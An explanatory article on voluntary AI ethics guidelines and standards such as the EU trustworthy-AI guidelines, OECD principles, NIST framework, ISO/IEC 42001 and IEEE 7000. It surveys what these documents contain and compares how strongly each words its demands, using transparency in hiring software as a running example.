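# Voluntary ethics guidelines and standards for trustworthy AI: how they are built and how far they are carried out

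## What voluntary AI guidelines and standards are

Voluntary AI guidelines and standards are documents on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), with no legal penalty for anyone who ignores them. They range from a page of values to a long set of procedures that an auditor can check. Governments, companies, professional bodies and standards organisations have issued hundreds of them since about 2016, and new ones still appear. Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that President Trump brought leading US technology executives together in September 2026 to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves.

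It is much easier to find out what an organisation has signed than what it did afterwards. Loose vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because people use "principle", "guideline" and "standard" almost interchangeably, although the three differ in how much they require and in whether an outsider could check compliance.

### The basic terms

A principle is a broad value that AI work should respect, such as fairness. Most people can agree to a principle, partly because it leaves so much open. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address fairness in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022). The document defines fairness as treatment, behaviour or outcomes that respect "established facts, societal norms and beliefs" and do not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination.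 It adds that ideas of fairness vary across cultures, generations and political opinions, so two companies could adopt the same fairness principle and mean quite different things by it. It also distinguishes fairness from the absence of bias. It defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system or person treats some groups compared with others. Bias does not always produce unfairness, and unfairness can have other causes.

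A guideline is a voluntary document that combines principles with advice on following them. For example, the European Union (EU) expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* sets out seven broad headings, followed by a list of questions that developers can use to check a system.

A standard is a document that gives rules or guidance for repeated use and is "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", in the words of a 1996 ISO/IEC guide quoted in 26k-estimation's *Is ISO 26000 ready for revision*. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, sets a common vocabulary for AI. Because the definition covers guidelines as well as rules, readers can tell little from the word "standard" about how demanding a document is. ISO also publishes technical reports, which only provide information. The 2022 overview is one of these, and it states that it does not advocate any particular set of values.

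The demands are written as normative statements, which say what someone must, should or may do. For example, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) state that "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". ISO drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Most AI guidelines are worded less strictly. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the statements in three AI documents by the ISO scheme, which required some judgement calls. It counts "must" and "critical" as requirements, "important" and "advisable" as recommendations, and "can" as a permission like "may", since the documents' writers did not seem to intend any difference between the two.

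In a voluntary standard, even a requirement worded with "shall" binds only organisations that claim to meet the standard.

A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, checks results and corrects itself. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. A company that follows it must have an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, audit itself and fix the problems found in the audits. The standard sets no thresholds for products, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups.

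Certification is written confirmation by an outside auditor that an organisation or product meets a standard's requirements. For example, an auditor might review a company's AI policy, risk records and internal audits, then issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO itself does not issue certificates. Many standards contain no requirements to check against, so organisations and products cannot be certified to them.

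ISO 26000 is an example of a standard that offers guidance without setting requirements. It covers social responsibility, meaning an organisation's effects on people and the environment, whatever its industry. Some national standards bodies now regard the lack of requirements as a weakness. In *Responsible Business Practices and Sustainability Reporting* (2026), a proposal for a new ISO committee, they write that ISO 26000 "lacks normative components for measurement, voluntary certification, and comparability".

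ISO 26000 contains nothing specific to AI, but ISO's AI experts have drawn on it. According to Lewis and colleagues, a group that began documenting ethical issues for ISO's AI subcommittee in 2019 was told not to adopt any specific set of values, which made the existing AI principles awkward to use. The group considered building on ISO 26000 instead, because ISO had already accepted it.

### What "voluntary" means

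Regulators do not fine companies for departing from a voluntary guideline. The OECD's AI principles are a Recommendation, a type of instrument that the OECD's legal note describes as "not legally binding" but also as a political commitment that governments should do their best to carry out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers its AI framework for voluntary use.

Ordinary law still applies. If a company's hiring software discriminates against women, the company may face a penalty under discrimination law, whether or not it has published a fairness principle. The EU expert group made this explicit by listing "lawful" as the first of three components of trustworthy AI, followed by "ethical" and "robust".

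Parties other than the issuer, such as large buyers, can also pressure companies to follow a voluntary document. The national bodies behind the ISO proposal expect new standards to help small firms understand what large industry is trying to conform to and supply the performance data that larger partners may expect of them. A supplier that would lose a contract without a certificate has little practical choice about getting one. Investors can apply similar pressure when they expect companies to report against a common framework, and some jurisdictions require such reporting.

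Lawmakers and regulators can also adopt texts that began as advice. The EU AI Act, for instance, gives certain standards legal effect. In the United States, the consultancy KPMG has suggested that regulators might use a voluntary draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark for diligence. This forecast is plausible, but it comes from a firm that advises companies on regulation, so it is weak evidence of what regulators will do.

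### Seven documents

Seven documents are especially useful to know, six on AI and one much older.

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of about 50 people that advised the European Commission, presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are meant for anyone who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by AI. A first draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group called its seven headings "key requirements", which is confusing because the headings, such as transparency and accountability, are principles in the ordinary sense, and only some of the sentences under them are worded as requirements. After a trial with outside organisations, the group published a final self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The guidelines have not changed since 2019.

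The OECD, whose 38 member countries are mostly wealthy, adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019. They form the first half of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The five principles are for everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, and five further recommendations are for governments. The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it rewrote its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 it added material on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and the ability to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. Research on the principles from before 2023 therefore describes an earlier wording.

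The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional association, published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019 after a long international consultation. The document is mainly for the engineers and other professionals who create and operate AI systems, so it gives more attention to professional competence than the EU or OECD texts do. Alongside it, IEEE began the P7000 series of formal standards on ethical issues.

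UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is mainly for the agency's member states, which then numbered 193, and like the OECD text it does not legally bind them.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a companion profile on generative AI, from July 2024, and a concept note of April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST is also revising the framework, but had not published a new version by December 2026. The revision is partly a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), directed the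 agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Organisations that base their procedures on a voluntary framework have no guarantee that its issuer will keep the contents the same.

Even the name of the subject has changed. Dickey's *AI by any other name* describes a White House order of September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, now uses the new term in its heading but still lists the framework under its old name.

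ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first regular review should come by 2028.

ISO published ISO 26000, *Guidance on social responsibility*, on 28 October 2010 for organisations of every type, size and location. It opened a periodic review of the standard in October 2024. In July 2026 the national standards bodies of Brazil, Britain, Denmark, France and India proposed the new committee mentioned above, with a revision of ISO 26000 in its programme "if approved". Voting on the committee closed on 1 October 2026, but approval would not in itself change the 2010 text.

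How to judge whether a document works depends on its intended reader. The OECD and UNESCO write largely for governments, and a government can follow their advice by passing a law or funding research without any company changing its products. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation that adopts it, so the natural place to look for its effects is inside that organisation.

### Decoupling

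Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and publishes the principle "Our AI treats every applicant fairly." To act on this, somebody would have to choose which groups to compare, measure how often the software ranks each group highly, decide how large a gap is acceptable, and have the authority to delay a release when the gap is too large. Nobody at the company has these responsibilities, so nobody tests for bias and the engineers work as they did before the principle was published.

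Decoupling occurs when an organisation formally adopts a policy or standard but its daily practice stays the same. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in 1977, arguing that organisations often take on formal structures because outsiders expect them to, and then shield everyday work from those structures. Decoupling does not require dishonesty, since executives who approve a fairness principle may believe in it and assume that someone else is handling the details.

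A management system standard makes decoupling harder because an auditor will ask for records, but decoupling is still possible. The company could write a procedure for bias testing, file a form for each release and never use the results in its decisions.

Decoupling is also different from honest failure, in which an organization changes its practice but does not reduce the harm. A team might test its software carefully, change it in response and still leave applicants no better off, perhaps because it measured the wrong thing. Telling these situations apart takes several kinds of evidence.

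### Kinds of evidence

Text analysis shows what a document recommends or requires. Lewis and colleagues found that all 19 normative statements in the OECD's 2019 principles were recommendations, while 21 of the 68 in the EU guidelines were requirements. Such analysis is cheap and easy to repeat because the documents are public. For the hiring company, it would show that the company had a fairness principle, but not whether an engineer had read it.

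Experiments can show whether reading a code of ethics changes the choices people make. A researcher gives the code to a randomly chosen group of software developers but not to the others, then presents everyone with the same dilemma. If the groups are large enough and choose differently, the code is the likely cause. However, the dilemma is usually hypothetical, and developers answering a questionnaire don't face a release deadline or pressure from a manager.

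Researchers can use interviews and surveys to learn about daily work. Engineers at the hiring company could explain that nobody is responsible for bias testing, or that someone once raised the issue and lost the argument. Such accounts are the most direct way to discover decoupling, but they depend on who agrees to talk and how frank they are. Surveys cover more people in less depth, and respondents may describe their own conduct too favorably.

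Disclosures show what companies say they do. Researchers score public reports against a fixed list of questions, such as whether the company describes how it tests for bias. They can then compare many firms, but a company that tests thoroughly will score badly if it publishes nothing, and a company may score well because its communications staff are skilled.

An audit goes further because an outsider checks the claim. The auditor may examine the management system to establish whether procedures exist and whether staff follow them. The auditor may also test the product, for example by giving the hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the rankings.

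Outcome studies measure whether harm falls, which is the question most people care about, but they are the hardest studies to do well. Companies with a certificate may discriminate less than companies without one simply because more careful companies sought certification in the first place. To rule this out, a researcher needs years of data, with figures from before and after adoption and a comparison group of similar companies that did not adopt. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since the end of 2023. ISO 14001, a management system standard for environmental performance, dates from 1996, so researchers have had time to compare the pollution records of companies that did and did not adopt it.

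## What surveys of many guidelines find in them

By 2019 there were too many AI guidelines for most people to read, and researchers had begun to compare them in bulk. They collect as many documents as they can find, tag every passage that expresses a principle, group similar tags under headings, and count the documents under each one. The count measures how common a topic is but not how strongly the demands are worded, and a one-line mention often counts the same as a whole chapter.

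### The main surveys

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 AI ethics documents. Scholarly databases do not index guidelines as they do journal articles, so the team started from four web pages that listed them, ran six Google searches, and followed the references in each document. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Their search ended on 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its AI Principles. One researcher tagged the texts, and two then sorted the 1,180 tags about ethical principles under eleven headings.

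No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half:

- transparency, in 73
- justice and fairness, in 68
- non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, in 60
- responsibility, in 60
- privacy, in 47

Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared a smaller set of guidelines, chosen for their influence on the international debate. The preprint covers 21 guidelines; the published version covers 22, according to *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*. Hagendorff counted a topic only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, except in documents so short that they mention each topic only briefly. In the preprint, privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 guidelines.

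Hagendorff also listed topics that most of the guidelines leave out. Eight of the 21 discuss the future of employment, two discuss protection for whistleblowers, and only one discusses hidden burdens such as energy use and the human work of labelling data. Only the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 text from the Université de Montréal, addresses democratic control of AI. Hagendorff wrote that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats, but the Asilomar AI Principles, which are among the 21, call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

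Hagendorff argues that the most common principles are common because engineers can express them in mathematics and address them with software. This explanation fits privacy and fairness better than accountability, which depends largely on who has to answer for a decision.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, objected to choosing documents by their popularity, because this hides less prominent views. They combined two existing inventories with their own web searches to collect 200 documents from 37 countries, which they sorted under 17 principles. The leading principles were much the same as in earlier surveys, with reliability and safety added. Governments most often named transparency (89.5%), while companies most often named reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%).

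The latest figures come from *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a 2026 reanalysis of the 200 guidelines. Transparency appears in 82.5% of them, reliability in 78% and fairness in 75.5%. Sustainability appears in 22%, labour rights in 19.5% and children's rights in 6% (12 documents). Although the reanalysis is recent, the guidelines date from 2014 to 2022, and Corrêa's team found that 129 of the 200 came from 2017 to 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so these percentages, like those in the other surveys, are best read as a historical record of what issuers wrote about AI before most people had used a chatbot.

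### How the method affects the numbers

Small coding choices can change how principles rank. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability as part of transparency, which came first. Hagendorff counted the two separately, and transparency, found in 15 of 21 documents, ranked behind privacy, accountability and fairness. Three other documents in Hagendorff's survey discuss explainability but not transparency. Counting these under transparency would raise its total to 18 and put it first.

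Sustainability varies even more. It appears in 17% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues read and in 22% of the 200. Hagendorff counted it together with the common good and well-being, and that combined topic appears in 15 of 21 documents (71%). The low figure for labour rights also depends partly on how coders classify passages, since they may file one about job losses and retraining under education or solidarity instead.

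Some of the documents are not independent of each other. Hagendorff's 21 documents include three reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group, and two versions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, so two organisations supply almost a quarter of the set. The G20, a forum of large economies, based its AI principles on the OECD's (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*), so a survey that includes both largely counts the same opinion twice.

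The languages and search terms used affect whose views a survey includes. The United States and Britain supplied 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, while no African or South American country supplied any. Corrêa's team could read Portuguese and Spanish, and still found only seven documents from Latin America, one from Africa and one from India. They doubt that this reflects a lack of interest, and point out that 17 of the 55 African Union states had data protection and privacy laws, which a search for AI guidelines would not turn up.

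In the study of 200 documents, one person reviewed every classification. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues write in their 2022 preprint that they wanted to avoid two researchers reading the same document differently. This makes the coding consistent, but any misjudgement by that reviewer affects the whole set. The published figures also contain discrepancies. The share of documents that offer practical tools, such as self-assessment questionnaires, is 27% in the preprint and 2% in the final version. The number of countries of origin is 46 in the 2026 reanalysis, not 37.

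None of this changes the broad finding that guidelines often cover transparency and rarely cover children's rights. But a difference of a few percentage points between two principles means very little.

### Newer and narrower collections

Researchers have since gathered more recent texts, though each collection covers only part of the field. Golpayegani and colleagues studied 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025, so the set extends into the period of generative AI. Eight of the 13 come from EU bodies, and none comes from a company. One of the documents, the EU AI Act, is binding law.

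Faveri and Bhasin (2026) covered much more of the world in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They checked 205 countries, found 95 national AI strategies published by the end of 2025, and coded 74 of them. They also included the regional strategies of the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. A national strategy is a plan for research, investment and regulation, so it is not quite a guideline, but it shows which values a government publicly endorses. Of the 74 strategies, 68 support the ethical use of AI. The strategies differ on whether to set goals for human rights, how far the public should take part in decisions, and whether to adopt principles such as diversity and inclusion. The African Union's members follow their regional strategy more closely than EU or Nordic-Baltic countries follow theirs, which is some evidence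 that shared AI policy is not purely Western.

*Evaluation of Document Similarity* (Suzuki, 2023) compared 49 corporate guidelines with the ten principles in UNESCO's Recommendation. A language model scored how close each guideline was in meaning to each principle, from 0 to 1. Privacy and data protection had the highest average, 0.70, and sustainability the lowest, 0.56. Sustainability was the weakest match for 35 of the 49 companies.

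This method is much faster than reading, but a high score shows only that two texts discuss similar things, not that they set the same requirements. A company's scores on the ten principles tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.87. Suzuki takes this as a sign that the principles depend on one another, but it could equally mean that the model was partly measuring how much a document reads like an ethics policy. The sample contains only English texts and ends in April 2023, so it offers little evidence about non-Western companies or corporate policy on generative AI.

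*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) follows a single company over a longer period, tracing OpenAI's vocabulary from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the 424 articles on the company's website contain the word "ethics" or a variant of it. In 2024, the peak year, the articles used such words seven times, compared with 687 uses of "safe" and "safety" and 386 of "risk". The article with the most uses announces the appointment of a compliance officer, and the word appears only in the officer's previous job title. OpenAI's research publications use the word more often, in 31 of 180, and two of the three that use it most had outside co-authors.

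Wilfley and colleagues read these results as evidence of ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without changing conduct. The counts only weakly support that reading, because a company that rarely mentions ethics is not obviously using the word for show, and it could be dealing with bias or privacy under the name of safety. The study gives better evidence about OpenAI's vocabulary. A survey that searched for "AI ethics" would miss most of what the company has published about the risks of its products.

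Word counts can also overstate how much a text discusses governance. OpenAI's articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, far more than in the years just after 2018, but mostly in the technical sense from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward. There, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

### Whether the documents agree

Jobin and colleagues described the guidelines as converging on five principles, and later surveys support them on which topics the guidelines cover. But Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Even transparency, the most common principle, means quite different things in different documents.

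Some documents call on developers to publish source code, while others call for disclosure of how a system uses data, its limitations, who is responsible for it, or how much money has gone into it. The intended audience also varies. Corrêa and colleagues quote a framework from the Chinese company Tencent that promises users "sufficient information" about a system's purpose and limits, and an explanation of its decisions "when appropriate". They contrast it with a guide by the consultancy PwC, which calls for exposing the reasoning behind each decision and tailoring explanations to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly propose technical solutions.

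A company that tells job applicants that software will rank them is transparent in one of these senses. But a rejected applicant still does not know the reason, and an auditor cannot examine the software.

Other principles have the same problem. Corrêa and colleagues found that in a paper by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, fairness means socio-economic opportunities for all, while in a set of principles from New Zealand it means the absence of unjust harm. Most documents make developers accountable for their systems, but some extend accountability to users and even to algorithms. Corrêa and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that compared how two texts from 2018 treat privacy. A Chinese white paper accepts that AI can obtain more information about people than they have consented to give, whereas an Indian discussion paper argues for raising public awareness so that people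 can consent effectively.

A single word can also cover many separate duties. Ryan and Stahl (2021), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, went through 91 guidelines, 82 of them from the 2019 survey, and wrote out what each principle asks of organisations that develop or use AI. They needed eight headings for transparency and 16 for justice and fairness. Under transparency alone, an organisation should, among other things:

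- document how its systems reach decisions, so that auditors can reproduce them
- keep track of where, how and when it obtained its data
- explain possible flaws and harms without jargon
- make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine
- tell governments how likely it is to reach particular technical milestones
- reconsider using systems that nobody can interpret in areas such as health care and criminal justice

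There are somewhat fewer distinct duties than headings, because Ryan and Stahl kept similar terms apart when in doubt. For example, "explainability" and "explicability" have separate headings although their contents overlap. The list also combines many guidelines, so an organisation that adopts one takes on only some of the duties. Even so, the duties require very different work. In an afternoon, a designer can add a notice telling customers they are talking to a machine, but making past decisions reproducible may require engineers to keep records of data and software versions for years.

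Justice and fairness covers an even wider range of measures, including using representative data, hiring people from varied backgrounds, letting a customer contest a refused loan, protecting whistleblowers and retraining workers whose jobs AI replaces. A company could do the first thoroughly and ignore the rest, and a survey would still count its guidelines as endorsing fairness.

Some of the duties also conflict. Jobin and colleagues note that developers may try to reduce bias by collecting larger and more diverse datasets, while protecting privacy requires giving people more control over their data. To check whether hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority, a team has to find out which applicants belong to it, yet many guidelines advise collecting as little personal data as possible. The team cannot decide what to do just by agreeing that fairness and privacy both matter, and Jobin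 and colleagues found that the guidelines left it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve such conflicts.

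## How the main documents turn values into requirements

Before an engineer can act on a value such as "transparency", somebody has to decide who must give which information to whom, and what records to keep so that another person can check the work. The main AI documents differ widely in how fully they settle these questions, partly because of their structure and choice of verbs.

### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

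The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* sets the rules for writing ISO and IEC standards. JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's standards bodies, still cite the 2021 edition in a briefing on changes to ISO's procedures. The Directives use "shall" for requirements, which allow no deviation, and "should" for recommendations, which identify a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" marks a permission, and "can" marks a possibility or a capability, as in "a model can lose accuracy over time".

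"Must" is not one of the four, although it is the strongest word available in ordinary English. ISO reserves it for constraints that come from outside the standard, such as a law. Similarly, IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* allows drafters to use "must" only for unavoidable situations, never to state a mandatory requirement. Writers of AI guidelines use "must" freely, so readers have to guess whether they meant a requirement in the ISO sense or wanted to sound firm.

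The choice of verb matters because an auditor can mark only a requirement, written with "shall", as met or not met. Suppose the company whose software ranks job applicants follows a standard that says "The organisation shall keep a log of every ranking for two years." If the auditor asks for a ranking from eighteen months ago and the company has no log of it, the auditor can record a breach. If the standard said "should", the company could explain that storage was expensive, and the auditor would have no breach to record because the drafters left room for other choices. "May" would make keeping a log and not keeping one equally acceptable, and "can" would only describe what is possible.

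Besides using the right verb, a requirement under the ISO/IEC rules has to be objectively verifiable. "The organisation shall be transparent" fails this test because two competent auditors could look at the same company and disagree. ISO (2019) deals with a similar problem in its guidance on how standards should refer to the law. It permits the sentence "The organization shall be aware of applicable legal requirements." It also permits a sentence requiring the organisation to document that it has access to those requirements and how it meets them. Where somebody will be assessing conformity, ISO prefers wording that either sets clear requirements for documents or processes or presupposes awareness of the law. Auditors can read a file but have no good way to inspect awareness. A drawback of this preference is that standards written for auditing tend to require paperwork.

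Drafting committees sometimes choose their verbs carelessly. KAN (2015), a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warned that this leaves users of a standard unsure what is binding. These committees have a rulebook, so the problem is likely to be worse in expert groups and ministries that have none.

### Transparency in the EU guidelines

The EU expert group built its guidelines in layers. It started from the fundamental rights in EU law and derived four ethical principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means openness about what a system does and why. The principles lead to the seven "key requirements":

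1. human agency and oversight: people can make their own decisions and stop the system if necessary
2. technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably and resists attack
3. privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and limits access to it
4. transparency: people can trace the system's decisions and learn its limits
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it
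6. societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers effects on jobs, democracy and the environment
7. accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress

The bottom layer is a list of questions about a particular system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI revised it after a trial that included fifty interviews with companies, and published the final version as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

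Thirteen of its questions are about transparency: six on traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct how a decision came about, two on explanations, and five on communication with users. To answer yes to all those that apply, the hiring company would need a log of its rankings, a record of the data and the model or rules that produced each one, continuing checks on the quality of inputs and outputs, explanations for users, regular surveys of whether users understand them, a statement of the system's limits and error rates, and training material. This list is fairly demanding, and a company could show most of it to an outsider.

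Organisations using the assessment list don't have to answer yes to any of its questions or have an outsider check their answers. The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes it as a self-assessment tool "intended for flexible use", from which organisations can take the parts that suit them. Using it does not guarantee that a system meets the seven requirements. Some questions are also very easy to satisfy. For example, one asks whether the organisation considered establishing an AI ethics review board, so a company that briefly discussed the idea and rejected it can truthfully answer yes.

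A question can also be narrower than the text that introduces it. The group writes that, as far as possible, organisations must explain AI decisions to the people directly or indirectly affected, so that those people can contest them. But the question that follows covers only explanations to "the users". In hiring, the user is a recruiter, while the person affected is the applicant, whom the group elsewhere calls a "subject". The company could therefore answer yes if it explained every ranking to recruiters but told applicants nothing.

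### Transparency in the OECD principles

The first half of the OECD Recommendation sets out five principles for AI actors, who should use AI to benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democracy, be open about their systems and able to explain them, keep those systems safe and secure, and answer for how the systems work. The second half advises governments on research funding, the conditions for an AI industry, policy, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

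People who work with the text treat its two halves differently. OECD (2024), the official report on how countries have implemented the Recommendation, lists all ten items as "Principles". Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, concentrates on the first five because it finds the advice to governments "less tangible". AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classes the whole text as applying primarily to government. That label fits, because the 47 jurisdictions listed as endorsing the principles in OECD's *Evolving with innovation* are countries and the European Union. A company therefore encounters the principles mostly through what its government does with them, unless it adopts them itself.

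Under the OECD's transparency principle, AI actors should provide "meaningful information", suited to the context, to give people a general understanding of AI systems, to let them know when they are dealing with one, to help those affected understand an output (only "where feasible and useful"), and to let those harmed by an output challenge it. The hiring company could respond with a page on its website, a line in the application form, a short explanation of what the software looks at, and an address for complaints. The OECD text is better than the EU checklist in one respect, because it plainly covers the rejected applicant. But it specifies no record, format or deadline, so the company could also decide that one vague paragraph counts as meaningful information.

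### Transparency in the NIST framework

NIST organised its framework around work that an organisation repeats over the life of a system. It has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture.
- Map establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers testing and tracking the risks that the mapping turned up.
- Manage covers what to do about them, including whether to release a system or withdraw it.

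Version 1.0 divides these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. It also lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "accountable and transparent" as one item and "explainable and interpretable" as another.

A company following the framework on transparency would have work to do under all four functions. Under Govern, it would write transparency into its procedures and keep an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, it would document the ranking software's knowledge limits and how recruiters are supposed to use and oversee the output. Under Measure, it would examine and document transparency risks, and explain and validate the model. Under Manage, it would tell affected people about incidents and errors, and record how it handled them.

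NIST wrote the 72 subcategories of its framework as descriptions of work already done, for example that certain risks "are examined and documented", without using "shall" or "should". A company can easily turn such a description into an internal check. However, NIST states that the framework is not a checklist and lets organisations choose the parts that fit their resources and risks. An organisation that says it "uses the NIST framework" may therefore have carried out most of the subcategories or very few.

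### Transparency in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 combines management clauses with a list of controls, which are specific measures for dealing with risks. The management requirements in clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. ISO uses the same sequence in its other recent management system standards, so a company already certified for information security will recognise most of it.

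Much of the work under these clauses produces documents. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, the guide to this common sequence, distinguishes information that "shall be available" from information that "shall be available" as evidence of conformity. An AI policy is the first kind because staff need to read it, while internal audit results are the second because they show that the audit took place.

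Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, ranging from AI policies to relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation does not have to adopt them all. It assesses its risks and decides how to treat them, compares its chosen controls with the annex, and then writes a "statement of applicability" that gives its reasons for including or leaving out each control. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice.

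Several of the standard's controls contribute to transparency, though none is called that. The hiring company would keep technical documentation for its software, event logs, and records of where its data came from. It would give users the information they need, provide a way for outsiders to report harmful effects, plan how to tell users about incidents, and document what it must report to other interested parties.

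An auditor can ask to see all of these documents, which is a large advance on the OECD text. The organisation mostly decides what they contain. The company could satisfy the control on user information by deciding that recruiters need a manual and applicants need only what the law requires, and writing down its reasons. The standard does require an assessment of a system's possible consequences for individuals and society, so an auditor could object if the company ignored that assessment in its reasons. How hard auditors press on such points depends more on certification practice than on the standard's wording.

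### Transparency in IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is a standard process for addressing ethical concerns while designing any kind of system, including AI. It describes how a design team should find out which values a product should serve, but doesn't prescribe the values themselves.

The team first describes how the system would operate, in what setting, and whom it would affect. It then elicits values from stakeholders by asking, from several ethical viewpoints, what benefits and harms the system would bring, how it would affect people's character, and which duties it might breach. The team can also draw questions from traditions specific to the place where people will use the system. It ranks the resulting values and records them in a register. Next, it turns each important value into "ethical value requirements", and these into requirements for the system itself. Finally, it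 looks for ways the design could conflict with those values and chooses measures to prevent this.

For the hiring software, one chain might run as follows:

- Value: transparency.
- Ethical value requirement: a rejected applicant can learn the main reasons for a low ranking.
- System requirement: the software stores the three factors that lowered each ranking most, and sends them to the applicant within a week of a request.

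The last line is far more specific than anything in the other four documents. A tester can check it by submitting a request and waiting a week. But the team writes this line itself, because the standard doesn't contain it, and a team that spoke only to recruiters might never have thought of it.

IEEE 7000 also treats transparency as an obligation on the project. One of its processes requires the team to tell stakeholders how it has addressed ethical concerns. A team could therefore conclude that its product needs little transparency and still have to be open about how it reached that conclusion. A separate standard, IEEE 7001, covers transparency as a product feature. It sets graded levels of transparency that an assessor can test, for different audiences such as users and accident investigators.

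### Counting the normative statements

In a 2020 paper, Lewis and colleagues made the closest study of the wording of such documents. They examined the OECD's 2019 principles, the EU guidelines and the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which they chose as prominent, internationally authoritative texts produced by consensus. Unlike earlier researchers, who had counted the topics in guidelines, they counted normative statements and sorted them by the strength of their wording.

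None of the three documents follows ISO's drafting rules, so Lewis and colleagues matched slightly different keywords to ISO's categories for each text. They treated "must", "required" and "critical" as marking requirements in the EU text, and "must", "shall" and "is needed" in the IEEE text. "Important" and "advisable" counted as recommendations, alongside "should", only in the IEEE text. If a sentence seemed to demand something but contained none of these keywords, they classed it as unspecified. They split any sentence that contained more than one separately verifiable demand.

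| Document | Statements | Requirements | Recommendations | Permissions | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | 19 | 0 | 19 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| EU guidelines | 68 | 21 (31%) | 39 (57%) | 7 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* | 43 | 13 (30%) | 29 (67%) | 0 | 1 (2%) |

All 68 EU statements come from the part of the guidelines that sets out the seven "requirements". Even on this generous reading, which treats "must" and "critical" as equivalent to "shall", the expert group worded only 21 of them as mandatory, so an organisation could ignore the other 47 and still follow every mandatory statement.

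The average also hides large differences between the seven headings:

| EU heading | Statements | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Technical robustness and safety | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Accountability | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Human agency and oversight | 16 | 2 | 13% |
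| Transparency | 9 | 1 | 11% |

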